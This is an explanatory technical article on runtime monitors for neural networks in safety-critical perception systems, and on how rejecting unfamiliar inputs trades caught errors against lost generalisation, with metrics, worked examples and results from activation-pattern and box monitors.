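# The trade-off between runtime monitoring of neural networks and their generalisation to unseen inputs

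## What a runtime monitor does and how it can cost a network its generalisation

A runtime monitor runs beside a neural network in operation and accepts or rejects each of its outputs. Engineers propose monitors for networks in self-driving cars, drones, aircraft and surgical robots, where a wrong output can injure someone and tests before release cannot cover everything a camera will record. Developers train a neural network by running it on many examples with known answers and adjusting its numerical weights, which determine its behaviour, until its outputs match those answers. Because they never write down a rule for recognising a pedestrian, they cannot check the finished network against one.

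*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for putting machine learning into a safety-critical system: programmers cannot write the function by hand, and a trained model can work well on data outside its training set. The second ability, called generalisation, includes giving correct answers on inputs gathered under changed conditions. A monitor that rejects whatever looks unlike the training data will tend to discard some of these answers. The trade-off is between the errors a monitor catches and the correct answers it discards.

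### What the network puts out and what the monitor observes

A car's developers might train an object detector for its forward camera on street images from clear days, with labels for cars, trucks and pedestrians. The detector returns a set of boxes for each image. Each box has a class label and a confidence score, as Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, and the deployed detector reports only boxes whose score passes a fixed threshold. An image classifier is simpler and returns one label for the whole image. Researchers first developed most monitoring methods for classifiers.

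A neural network processes an image through many layers of small computing units, and the values these units take for a given image are called its activations. The last layer of a classifier outputs one number per class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into scores that add up to one. Networks often give high scores to wrong answers, so the scores are a poor guide to whether an answer can be trusted, even though they look like probabilities.

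A monitor can tap this chain at several points, and the surveys of 2025 classify monitors accordingly. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, first separate internal monitors from external ones. With an internal monitor, developers train the network itself to report how far its answer deserves trust, or to decline to answer. An external monitor is a separate component, which may observe the input, the activations, the output or the signal of some other sensor. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, cover only monitors that leave the network unmodified, since these need no retraining and do not disturb a certification that the network already has. They use three groups:

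- **Input monitors** examine the camera image itself. Some compare its brightness or noise with the training images. Others use an autoencoder, a second network that has learned to compress and rebuild the training images and that rebuilds strange ones badly. Simple image statistics pick up fog or water drops on the lens but miss subtler changes, such as an unknown kind of object.
- **Activation monitors** compare the activations for the current image with those recorded in training. They have more to go on, often at a high price in computing.
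- **Output monitors** use the scores, or check the answers for consistency: a pedestrian should not vanish and reappear from one video frame to the next. They are cheap, and confident wrong answers defeat those that rely on the scores.

The monitor's position matters for generalisation. Ferreira and colleagues point out that an input monitor has difficulty anticipating failures on particular images because it is independent of the network. Two networks with different weights may cope with different foggy images, yet an input monitor would make the same decisions for both. Checks against another sensor, such as a laser scanner, avoid that problem when the task is partly geometric, but they cannot help with a purely semantic question such as an object's class. Neither survey identifies one kind of monitor as the best.

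More recent work also sorts monitors by what they are meant to detect. Dario and colleagues distinguish monitors for conditions outside the operational design domain (ODD, the stated conditions under which a system should work), for inputs unlike the training data, and for failures of the network itself. Guidance from the European aviation safety agency EASA lists the input, the output and the "situation representation" as things to monitor. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), there is still no established monitor for the situation representation, the network's internal picture of the scene.

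### What follows a rejection

Most studies of monitoring do not cover what the system should do after an alarm, but a moving car has to respond somehow. Ferreira and colleagues review the options. The most common is to switch to a simpler controller that does not depend on the suspect network. Such a controller is hard to build for camera vision, because often no other component can find a pedestrian in the image. The default is then to hand control to the driver or to brake. A handover is dangerous when the situation demands a fast reaction, and an emergency stop may be dangerous on a motorway. If the system can identify the cause of the problem, it can use milder remedies, such as removing haze from the image and running the network again, or switching from a faulty sensor to a backup.

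The harm from discarding a correct answer depends on the fallback. With a good backup sensor, there may be almost none. If the only fallback is hard braking, a needless rejection is itself a hazard, and counting discarded answers will understate the harm.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

The theory of monitoring needs to distinguish unfamiliar inputs from difficult ones. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) call data in-distribution when the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and their correct labels Y is the same in use as in training. For the car, a new photograph of a pedestrian from the same streets on another clear day would qualify. All other data is out-of-distribution (OOD) and comes in two main forms.

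Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X), the relation of label to input, does not. For example, fog changes how a pedestrian looks, but "pedestrian" is still the right label. Under semantic shift, the relation itself changes, typically because a new class appears. If a dog runs into the road and the network has no label for dogs, it can report a pedestrian, a truck or nothing at all, and none of these is correct. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*.

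Papers use these terms differently. Ferreira and colleagues call the dog a "novelty" and reserve "semantic shift" for known objects in odd forms, such as an overturned truck. Under the definitions of Li and Tamang, the overturned truck is a covariate shift because it is still a truck.

None of these terms mentions whether the network is right. For that, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the model scope. If f(x) is the network's answer to input x and Ω(x) the correct answer, the scope of f is the set

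D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }.

The scope D_f depends on the weights of the network f. A perfect monitor for f accepts all inputs in D_f and no others, while a perfect OOD detector accepts all in-distribution inputs and no others, regardless of the network's outputs.

These two ideal monitors disagree in two cases. The first is a familiar image that the network gets wrong, such as the pedestrian it misses on a clear day. The OOD detector lets this error through. The second is an unfamiliar image that the network gets right, such as the pedestrian it finds in fog. Dario and colleagues call this second case "ML generalisation". Guérin and colleagues observe that a good OOD detector will reject these inputs, which lowers the system's availability, its readiness to deliver a correct service. The second case cannot occur with new classes, because no answer about the dog could have been right, so a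 detector that responded only to new classes would not reduce generalisation. The conflict comes from covariate shift, and *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) reports continuing debate over which inputs a model should handle and which a detector should reject.

Two conventions move the boundary. The first is which inputs count. Dario and colleagues ignore correct answers outside the ODD because such inputs should never reach the network, so if the car's makers exclude fog from its operating conditions, rejecting foggy images does not count as lost generalisation. The second is the standard for a right answer. Detector studies usually accept a box if its overlap with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover, is at least 0.5. Dario and colleagues require 0.7, and count a whole image as wrong if it contains one false or missing box. A stricter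 standard shrinks the model scope, so more rejections are justified.

### The four cases

Each output is right or wrong, and the monitor accepts or rejects it. For the car this gives four cases:

| | Monitor accepts | Monitor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Network right** | Useful answer: the network finds the pedestrian in fog and the car slows down | False rejection: the network finds the pedestrian in fog, but the monitor discards the answer |
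| **Network wrong** | Missed error: the network labels the dog a truck and the car acts on it | Caught error: the network labels the dog a truck and the fallback takes over |

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the inputs are in-distribution. Such a monitor would leave the cells for false rejections and missed errors empty. Lost generalisation is in the upper right cell, "right but rejected". In a broad sense, every image in that cell counts, since every image in operation is new to the network. In the narrower sense of Dario and colleagues, only the unfamiliar images count. In their simplest form, three standard measures, the safety gain, the residual hazard and the availability cost, are the shares of all inputs that are caught errors, missed errors and false rejections, respectively.

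Developers usually cannot fill in this table while a car is on the road, because without the correct answer they cannot distinguish a caught error from a false rejection. They have to record the images and label them afterwards, or estimate the shares beforehand on a labelled test set.

### Two ways to lose correct answers

Monitoring can reduce generalisation in two ways. The simpler one involves a post-hoc monitor, which developers add to a trained network without changing its weights. For example, the network still detects a pedestrian in fog, but the monitor discards the detection, which moves the case from the left of the table to the right. Developers can reverse this loss by loosening the threshold or switching the monitor off.

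The other route begins with a weakness of post-hoc monitors. Li and colleagues point out that training a model only to tell trucks from cars does not require it to learn what separates either from a dog, so it may label a dog a truck with high confidence. A monitor that relies on the network's activations or scores may then miss the error. One remedy is outlier training, in which developers add images of unknown things to the training set and train the network to spread its scores evenly over the classes for those images. This changes the network's weights, which may change its answers on every other image. If the network becomes less confident on images of fog as well as on images of dogs, it may no longer detect the pedestrian. The case then moves from the upper row of the table to the lower one, and adjusting the monitor's threshold cannot move it back. Internal monitors can carry the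 same risk because they are also part of the network's training.

In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They used clean test images and copies with added random noise. The last column gives the share of unknown-class images that the monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images.

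| Network and monitor | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | Unknown images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, softmax score as monitor | 96.11% | 87.35% | 41.96% |
| Outlier training, even scores on outliers | 96.04% | 72.57% | 6.63% |
| Zhang and colleagues' own outlier training | 96.02% | 88.01% | 5.89% |

Outlier training made unknown images far easier to detect but lowered accuracy under noise by almost 15 percentage points. Clean accuracy barely changed, so a developer who tested only on clean images would not have noticed the loss. The last row suggests that the loss is avoidable. Its size also varies with the data. On ImageNet-200, a larger benchmark with 200 classes, the same standard outlier training lowered accuracy under noise only from 74.84% to 74.75%, but it also improved detection much less.

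Zhang and colleagues tried three other post-hoc scores on the ordinary network in the first row, and its accuracy was the same each time because its weights had not changed. Post-hoc monitoring still rejects some correct answers, which the accuracy figures don't reflect because they count every image, including those the monitor would reject. At the 95% threshold, the monitor rejects 5% of the clean images, but the network is wrong on only 3.89% of all clean images. The monitor therefore rejects correct answers for at least 1.11% of all clean images, even if it ranks the images perfectly. We can't tell from these figures how many noisy images it rejects.

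### Between rejecting everything and rejecting nothing

The trade-off has two trivial solutions. The first, described by Bensalem and colleagues, is a monitor so restrictive that it raises a warning on every input. They write that the network is then safe, "although the performance is bad". The car would never act on its camera, and it would be only as safe as its fallback. Braking on a motorway, for example, may not be safe. The second solution is a monitor that rejects nothing. It discards no correct answers but also catches no errors, so the car drives exactly as it would without a monitor.

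Bensalem and colleagues hold that safety takes priority when a balance is necessary, but this does not settle how many correct answers are worth giving up to catch one more error. That number will depend partly on where the system operates. They define a network's generalisation error as its probability of being wrong on an input drawn from the operational profile, which weights each input by how often it occurs in use. The same weighting applies to false rejections. With the same network and threshold, a monitor that rejects every foggy image will reject few correct answers in a desert and many on a foggy coast.

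## Measuring what a monitor saves and what it throws away

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guérin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposed safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. Computing them as simple shares of all inputs assumes that every error is equally bad and that a false rejection never reduces safety. Their general definitions make neither assumption.

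### The general definitions

A system that acts on a network's answer passes through a series of states until its run ends. For example, a car whose detector reports no pedestrian drives on and may hit someone a few frames later. Guérin and colleagues give each state two scores. The safety reward is high while nobody is in danger and very low after a collision, and the mission reward measures the system's progress on its task. Engineers set the mission reward during design and take the safety reward from the system's safety analysis. Summing each reward over the states that follow an answer gives the return functions, the safety return S and the mission return M.

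Let S(f, x) be the safety return when network f answers input x without a monitor, S(f+m, x) the return with monitor m in place, and S(Ω, x) the return if the system received the correct answer. M works the same way. The three measures are averages over the operational design domain, with each input weighted by its likelihood:

- Safety gain: SG = average of S(f+m, x) − S(f, x)
- Residual hazard: RH = average of S(Ω, x) − S(f+m, x)
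- Availability cost: AC = average of M(f, x) − M(f+m, x)

SG and RH sum to the average of S(Ω, x) − S(f, x), which is the hazard of the network without a monitor. A monitor changes how much of that hazard remains, but not the total. SG can be negative because a rejection sometimes puts the system in more danger than the network's answer would have.

Nobody can compute these averages exactly, because that would require an exact model of everything that could follow a camera frame in traffic and the correct answer for every possible input. Guérin and colleagues therefore estimate the returns with a simpler rule and average them over a labelled test set. Their results depend on the rule's assumption about how much errors and rejections reduce the return, and on the test set's assumption about the conditions the system will meet.

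### Counting images

The simplest rule for a classifier sets the safety return to 0 if the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the answer, and to 1 otherwise. It sets the mission return to 0 if the network is right and the monitor rejects the answer, and to 1 otherwise.

Take an image that the network gets wrong. Without a monitor its safety return is 0. If the monitor rejects the answer, the return rises to 1, which adds 1 to the safety gain. If the monitor accepts it, the return stays 1 below that of a correct answer, which adds 1 to the residual hazard. An image that the network gets right has a safety return of 1 in any case, but a rejection lowers its mission return by 1. For n images this gives

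SG = TP / n, RH = FN / n, AC = FP / n,

where the true positives TP are caught errors, the false negatives FN are missed errors, and the false positives FP are false rejections.

Suppose a network gets 800 of 1,000 images right, and its monitor rejects 300 images, including 100 of the 200 that the network got wrong. The table compares this monitor with one that rejects 300 images at random and a perfect one that rejects all 200 errors before any correct answer.

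| | No monitor | Example monitor | Random rejection | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 0 | 100 | 60 | 200 |
| Correct answers rejected | 0 | 200 | 240 | 100 |
| Safety gain | 0 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Residual hazard | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Availability cost | 0 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Coverage | 100% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Share of correct answers lost | 0% | 25% | 30% | 12.5% |
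| Accuracy on accepted images | 80% | 85.7% | 80% | 100% |

The example monitor raises accuracy on the accepted images from 80% to 85.7%, but it reduces the number of correct answers the system delivers from 800 to 600. It catches 100 errors, only 40 more than the 60 that would be caught on average by rejecting the same number of images at random. A monitor no better than random rejection can therefore look helpful if its safety gain is reported without its rejection rate.

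Whether the example monitor is worth having depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a discarded correct answer. Suppose a missed error does c times as much harm, and a caught error does none. The total harm is 200c without a monitor, 100c + 200 with the monitor, and 800 if the system rejects everything. The monitor is the best of the three only if c is between 2 and 6. Below 2, using the network without a monitor does the least harm, and above 6, rejecting everything does.

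The result depends as much on the evaluation data. The example monitor rejects half of all errors and a quarter of all correct answers. If it kept these rates with a network that is right on 950 of 1,000 images, it would discard about 238 correct answers to catch 25 errors, or more than nine correct answers per error, compared with two before.

### Classification, driving and drone landing

Guérin and colleagues applied the measures to three systems and evaluated each in two ways to show how much the choice of evaluation changes the result. They did not try to build good monitors.

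The classification experiment used a small network trained on CIFAR-10, with a test accuracy of 79%. Changing the brightness of the test images created a distribution shift. One monitor used features from the network's third layer, and the other used features from a separately trained autoencoder. Both compared a new image's features with those of the training images, using a threshold that would discard 30% of the training data.

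When the task was to catch the network's errors, the autoencoder monitor had a safety gain of 0.184, a residual hazard of 0.140 and an availability cost of 0.304. The corresponding figures for the monitor on the network's own features were 0.074, 0.251 and 0.154. This second monitor rejected 22.8% of the images (0.074 + 0.154), and the network was wrong on 32.5% of them all (0.074 + 0.251). Rejecting 22.8% at random would give the same safety gain, 0.228 × 0.325 = 0.074. The autoencoder monitor did slightly better than random rejection, with a safety gain of 0.184 against an expected 0.158, but it discarded 45% of the network's correct answers.

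In the other evaluation, the monitors had to detect images with altered brightness. The safety return is 0 for an altered image that the monitor accepts, whether or not the network classified it correctly. Under this rule, the autoencoder monitor had a much higher safety gain than the other monitor. But rejecting an altered image that the network classified correctly also raises a monitor's score, so the measured safety gain includes lost generalisation.

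The driving experiment used the CARLA simulator to stage a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. A detector located pedestrians so that an emergency brake could stop the car. The monitor stopped the car immediately if image contrast fell too low or if the detector's bounding boxes appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. Guérin and colleagues ran 53 simulations of 220 frames each, with twelve kinds of image fault, such as smoke, rain and sun flare. They first counted detection errors frame by frame, then measured accidents and driving time.

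| Evaluation | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, errors per frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Driving, accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone landing, dangerous candidates | 0.805 | 0.195 | not applicable |
| Drone landing, zone finally chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | not applicable |

Frame by frame, the monitor caught about three quarters of the errors and rarely discarded a correct answer. Over whole runs, it prevented only half of the accidents and removed 80% of the driving time. Availability is so much lower over whole runs mainly because the fallback keeps the car stopped for the rest of the run once it brakes, so an early false alarm removes nearly all of the driving time. If false alarms fell independently on 6.5% of frames, the first would come after about 15 frames on average. Justified stops also count towards the 80%.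 The accident figures are based on few events, since 15% of 53 simulations is about eight.

In the drone experiment, a drone that has lost its position must find a place to land in a city. A network labels each pixel of a camera image, and the system proposes circular landing zones without roads or buildings. The monitor examines each zone again at full resolution and rejects any in which it finds a forbidden pixel. If no zone is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is. The test set had 420 images, made from 70 originals and five kinds of perturbation. Guérin and colleagues left out availability cost because the only aim of an emergency landing is people's safety.

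The monitor removed about four fifths of the hazard when judged on the dangerous zones it rejected, but about a third when judged on the zone where the drone would finally land. The first evaluation does not count false rejections, which matter because a drone that rejects its only safe zone may come down on a road.

Ferreira and colleagues also argue that a monitor should be judged within its system, by running the same scenarios with and without the monitor. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) later adopted the three measures for driving, and Dario and colleagues adopted them for runway detection.

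### AUROC and the false positive rate

Most studies of OOD detection report other measures. A detector gives each image a score and rejects those above a threshold. Here, a higher score means a more suspicious image. Evaluators label each test image "reject" or "accept". The true positive rate is the share of "reject" images that the detector rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of "accept" images that it rejects.

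Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and plotting one against the other gives the receiver operating characteristic curve. The area under this curve, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen "reject" image scores higher than a randomly chosen "accept" image, with ties counted as half. AUROC is 50% for random guessing and 100% for perfect separation.

FPR95 measures performance at a single threshold, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) describes two opposite conventions for the metric. Some studies set the threshold to reject 95% of OOD inputs and report the share of in-distribution inputs also rejected. Others set it to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs and report the share of OOD inputs also accepted. The second convention fixes the rejection rate for in-distribution inputs at 5%, so the result doesn't measure false rejections.

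Both AUROC and FPR95 depend on how evaluators label images with a covariate shift. Imagine 1,000 clear images that a network gets right, 1,000 images of unknown classes that it must get wrong, and 1,000 foggy images of which it gets 800 right. A detector gives all clear images low scores and gives the foggy images the same spread of high scores as the unknown classes. In use it would discard nearly all of the 800 correct answers in fog. The test results would be as follows, with FPR95 measured after rejecting 95% of the "reject" images:

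| Treatment of the foggy images | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the test set | 100% | 0% |
| All labelled "reject" | 100% | 0% |
| All labelled "accept" | 75% | 47.5% |
| Labelled by whether the network is right | 77.8% | 42.2% |

The detector looks perfect in the first two rows, and real benchmarks have used both designs. The classic design leaves such images out and tests only for new classes. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) showed the weakness of this design using MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, as the familiar data. A score built only to detect covariate shift beat all previous methods and was nearly perfect, using simple statistics from the network's early layers. The images of new classes evidently looked different enough from the digits that a detector could flag them without recognising anything new in their content.

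Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested such scores in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of about 40 methods. For a classifier trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they added corrupted images, images in other styles and newly collected photographs to the set that detectors should accept. On the harder unknown classes, most detectors' AUROC fell by more than 10%. When the highest softmax score was used as a detector, its AUROC fell from 76.02% to 60.79%. MOS had the smallest drop, from 72.85% to 66.17%. Zhang, Yang and colleagues warn that detectors that behave this way can harm the classifier's generalisation.

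However, their design labels images "accept" even when the classifier gets them wrong. The classifier's accuracy was 76.18% on the original images and only 54.35% once the shifted ones were included, so it misclassified nearly half of the images labelled "accept". Rejecting those images lowered a monitor's AUROC, even though a monitor is meant to reject errors. The fall in AUROC shows that detectors react to covariate shift, but not how many correct answers they would discard.

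Other evaluations label every covariate-shifted image "reject". The "Covariate Shift OOD" test in *DisCoPatch* (2025) consists of corrupted images of known classes, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) treats corrupted and restyled ImageNet pictures as inputs to detect. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) justifies this practice by arguing that such shifts can make a network unreliable. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* adds that a shift can make the task ill-posed even when the classes stay the same, in which case no network should be expected to answer.

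This argument holds only for some shifts. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, measured a standard ImageNet classifier under 15 kinds of corruption. Its error rate ranged from 24.7% for the mildest change in brightness to 93.0% for the strongest impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the image. A detector that rejected all of these images would have a perfect AUROC in both conditions. It would discard few correct answers under the noise, but about three correct answers for every error under the brightness change.

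Labelling each image by whether the network is right avoids this problem, and a false positive is then a false rejection. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, call this task failure detection, to distinguish it from new-class detection. AUROC on this task measures only how well the monitor ranks images, not how often the network is right, as Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) point out in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. Monitors on two different networks can have the same AUROC but discard very different numbers of correct answers for each error they catch.

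The result also depends on the mix of conditions, because AUROC compares images across conditions as well as within them. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared pairs of monitoring scores on the corrupted images. In 14 of 18 comparisons, one score won under every kind of corruption in the first half of the test. On fresh images, ten of these 14 winners provably stayed ahead for every possible mix of corruptions. Three were undecided, and one fell behind by at least 0.05 AUROC under a particular mix. When the corruptions were grouped into four families, all 15 winners stayed ahead. Reversals seem uncommon in this setting, though the test covered only one network.

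### Risk-coverage curves

Selective classification is the study of classifiers that may decline to answer. Researchers in this field plot selective risk, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, against coverage, the share of inputs the classifier answers. Each threshold for accepting an answer gives a point on the curve. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) traces the method to El-Yaniv and colleagues in 2010.

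The example monitor gives one point on such a curve, at 70% coverage and 14.3% selective risk. Random rejection, the baseline in *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), gives a flat line at the network's overall error rate, which is 20% here. A perfect ranking has zero risk up to 80% coverage. Beyond that, the monitor has to accept errors, and the risk rises to 20% at full coverage.

Unlike AUROC, the curve contains everything needed for the three safety measures in their per-image form. If the network's error rate is e, then at coverage φ and selective risk r

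RH = φr, SG = e − φr, AC = (1 − e) − φ(1 − r).

For the example monitor, the last formula gives 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.857 = 0.2, as before.

The usual summary of the curve is the area under it (AURC), where lower is better. Traub and colleagues argue that AURC overweights errors made with high confidence. At low coverage the monitor accepts few answers, so one confident error among ten accepted answers counts as a risk of 10%, even if the system handled 1,000 inputs. They replace selective risk with "generalised risk", which is the same as the residual hazard: the share of all inputs where the system's answer is wrong and the monitor accepts it. They then average this over all coverages. This substantially changed the ranking of methods on five of their six datasets.

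Evaluating OOD detectors by risk and coverage can also show that a detector may help to avoid errors even if it can hardly recognise unfamiliar inputs. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors for networks that predict the properties of materials, and their average AUROC for telling familiar from unfamiliar materials was near chance. It also measured how much error fell when the system abstained on the most suspicious inputs, on a scale where 0 matches random abstention and 1 matches a perfect choice of inputs. Every detector had a positive median on this scale.

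A risk-coverage curve applies only to the kinds of images used to draw it. A curve drawn from clear images doesn't show how many correct answers the monitor would discard in fog. Combining clear and foggy images in one curve can obscure a heavy loss in fog if the loss in clear weather is light. Evaluators therefore need a separate curve, drawn from labelled images, for each condition in which the system will run.

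## Monitors built from the activations recorded in training

Where developers draw the line between familiar and unfamiliar inputs affects whether a monitor accepts a correct answer about a pedestrian in fog. In one family of activation monitors, developers draw this line explicitly. They run the training images through the trained network again, record the activations in one or more layers, and define a region that encloses them. In operation, the monitor accepts an answer if the current activations lie inside the region.

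These monitors are added after training, so they reduce generalisation only by rejecting inputs the network would have handled correctly. The main way to control this loss is to adjust the size of the region of activations that the monitor accepts. Many researchers in this area come from formal methods, the field that proves properties of programs, and they call this region an abstraction. A looser, or "coarser", abstraction accepts more novel inputs, both harmless and harmful.

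### On/off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, used the simplest possible record. Many networks consist of units, or neurons, of a type called ReLU, which output zero unless their weighted input is positive. Each neuron is therefore either on or off for a given image. Neurons near the output tend to respond to high-level features, so a new on/off pattern there suggests a combination of features that did not occur in training. Developers build the monitor in three steps:

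1. They run the training images through the network and keep those it classifies correctly.
2. For each class, they store every on/off pattern that occurs in the chosen layer.
3. They add all patterns within Hamming distance γ of a stored one. The Hamming distance is the number of neurons in which two patterns differ.

At runtime, the monitor rejects the network's answer if the current pattern is not in the set for the predicted class.

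Suppose the layer has four neurons, which allows 16 patterns, and training left a single pattern for "pedestrian", 1010. With γ = 0 the monitor accepts only 1010. With γ = 1 it also accepts 0010, 1110, 1000 and 1011, which makes five patterns. Another six differ from 1010 in exactly two neurons, so γ = 2 admits 11 of the 16. In general, one stored pattern in a layer of n neurons admits

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, γ)

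patterns, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of n. For 40 neurons and γ = 2 this gives 821 patterns out of about 1.1 trillion. The same γ can thus be very loose in a small layer and very strict in a large one, and the total also depends on how many patterns the training images left behind.

Cheng and colleagues store the sets in binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that test one neuron at a time and share the branches common to several patterns. A lookup therefore takes at most one step per neuron, however many patterns the set contains. Enlarging the set also takes little computation. The algorithm marks each neuron in turn as "don't care", which turns 1010 into -010, 1-10, 10-0 and 101-. Together, these entries cover exactly the five patterns for γ = 1.

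The diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons. For larger layers, Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons that most influence the score of the class in question. An ignored neuron may be on or off, so each one doubles the number of full patterns the monitor accepts. The choice of neurons is therefore a second way to control how coarse the monitor is.

Cheng and colleagues write that an abstraction should be "abstract enough, but not too abstract". Nearly every new image counts as unseen if the abstraction barely extends beyond the recorded patterns, but if it is too coarse, the monitor never warns because every image counts as seen. They suggest raising γ step by step on a labelled validation set until a warning is likely to coincide with an error.

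They tried this on two classifiers. One recognised MNIST digits, and they monitored a layer of 40 neurons. The other recognised German traffic signs from a benchmark called GTSRB, where they built a monitor for the stop sign alone, using 21 of the layer's 84 neurons. Their published percentages fit the following counts, for 10,000 digits and 240 images in the stop-sign test:

| Classifier | γ | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Correct answers rejected per error caught |
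|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 82 | 684 | 8.3 |
| MNIST | 1 | 44 | 157 | 3.6 |
| MNIST | 2 | 19 | 41 | 2.2 |
| Stop sign | 0 | 8 | 71 | 8.9 |
| Stop sign | 1 | 7 | 29 | 4.1 |
| Stop sign | 2 | 7 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Stop sign | 3 | 6 | 5 | 0.8 |

The digit classifier made 119 errors. With γ = 0, the monitor caught 69% of them and rejected 7% of the correct answers. With γ = 2, it rejected only 0.4% of the correct answers but caught just 16% of the errors. The trade-off was much better for the stop sign, where going from γ = 0 to γ = 3 let the monitor accept 66 more correct answers while catching two fewer errors. That comparison rests on a handful of errors, but it suggests that the loss in detection from widening the region depends on how far the errors lie from the recorded patterns. Most of the digit errors were only one or two neurons away.

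Cheng and colleagues point out that any pattern the monitor reports as unseen is guaranteed to be absent from the stored set. The network's answer can still be correct, as it was for about two thirds of the warnings on digits with γ = 2. The validation images came from the same source as the training images, so the table gives false rejections in the broad sense and does not cover fog or noise.

### Boxes

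An on/off pattern ignores how strongly a neuron responds. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) instead records the lowest and highest value of each neuron over the correctly classified training images of a class. These ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron. The monitor rejects an answer if any neuron's value falls outside its range.

Boxes work with any type of neuron and need only two numbers per neuron. In Henzinger and colleagues' MNIST test, a box monitor on four layers took 8 seconds to build and 2 seconds to check 10,000 images. An on/off monitor on one layer took 48 seconds to build and 17 seconds to run the check, and it ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons.

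A small example from Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, shows how a box can be too loose. Five training images produce these values in two neurons:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Second neuron | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

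The box runs from 0.1 to 1.0 for the first neuron and from 0.2 to 1.0 for the second. A new image at (0.6, 0.7) falls well inside it, although no training image came near that point. This happens because separate ranges ignore how neurons vary together, as Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) explain in their tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*. In the training images, a high first value always comes with a low second one.

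Henzinger and colleagues therefore group the recorded values into clusters and fit a box to each cluster. The first three images give the box [0.1, 0.2] × [0.5, 1.0], and the other two give [0.6, 1.0] × [0.2, 0.3]. The point (0.6, 0.7) is now outside both boxes, as it should be. But a new image at (0.21, 0.8) is also outside both, although it is only 0.01 from the first box.

Developers can enlarge the boxes to accept such near misses. Growing the first box by 20% around its centre gives [0.09, 0.21] × [0.45, 1.05], which contains the near miss. To contain (0.6, 0.7) as well, one of the two boxes would have to grow to nine times its size in each direction.

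The number of clusters also controls coarseness. The clustering algorithm keeps adding clusters until the relative improvement in fit drops below a threshold τ, so a smaller τ gives more boxes and makes them tighter. Developers can make the monitor stricter by checking several layers and accepting an answer only if it passes the check at every one.

Henzinger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of false warning. If the activations lie just outside a box, the box is too tight and enlarging it slightly will help. If they lie far outside, the network has processed the image in a way that never occurred in training, and more training data is needed. A false warning about a correctly classified image taken in thick fog may well be of the second kind. Boxes large enough to include that image's activations would probably also include those of images from many new classes.

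Their experiments used four image collections: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. They trained each network on some of the classes and treated the rest as novelties. For MNIST with five known classes, enlarging the boxes by a factor of 0.09 removed all false warnings. GTSRB has fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few to fill out the boxes, so they used a τ of 0.3 instead of 0.07 and enlarged the boxes by 10%.

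They also built monitors that included the test images of the known classes. This necessarily eliminated false warnings, because a box never rejects an image that helped to build it. The detection of new classes often barely changed. On these collections, the monitors could therefore often accept more familiar images without accepting many more novelties. All of the novelties were unknown classes, so the experiments do not measure how monitors respond to known objects under changed conditions.

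Henzinger and colleagues tried "octagons", which are tighter than boxes because they also limit each pair of neurons. Octagons took 121 seconds, compared with 2 for boxes. Boxes on four layers also detected more novelties and raised fewer false warnings than octagons on one layer.

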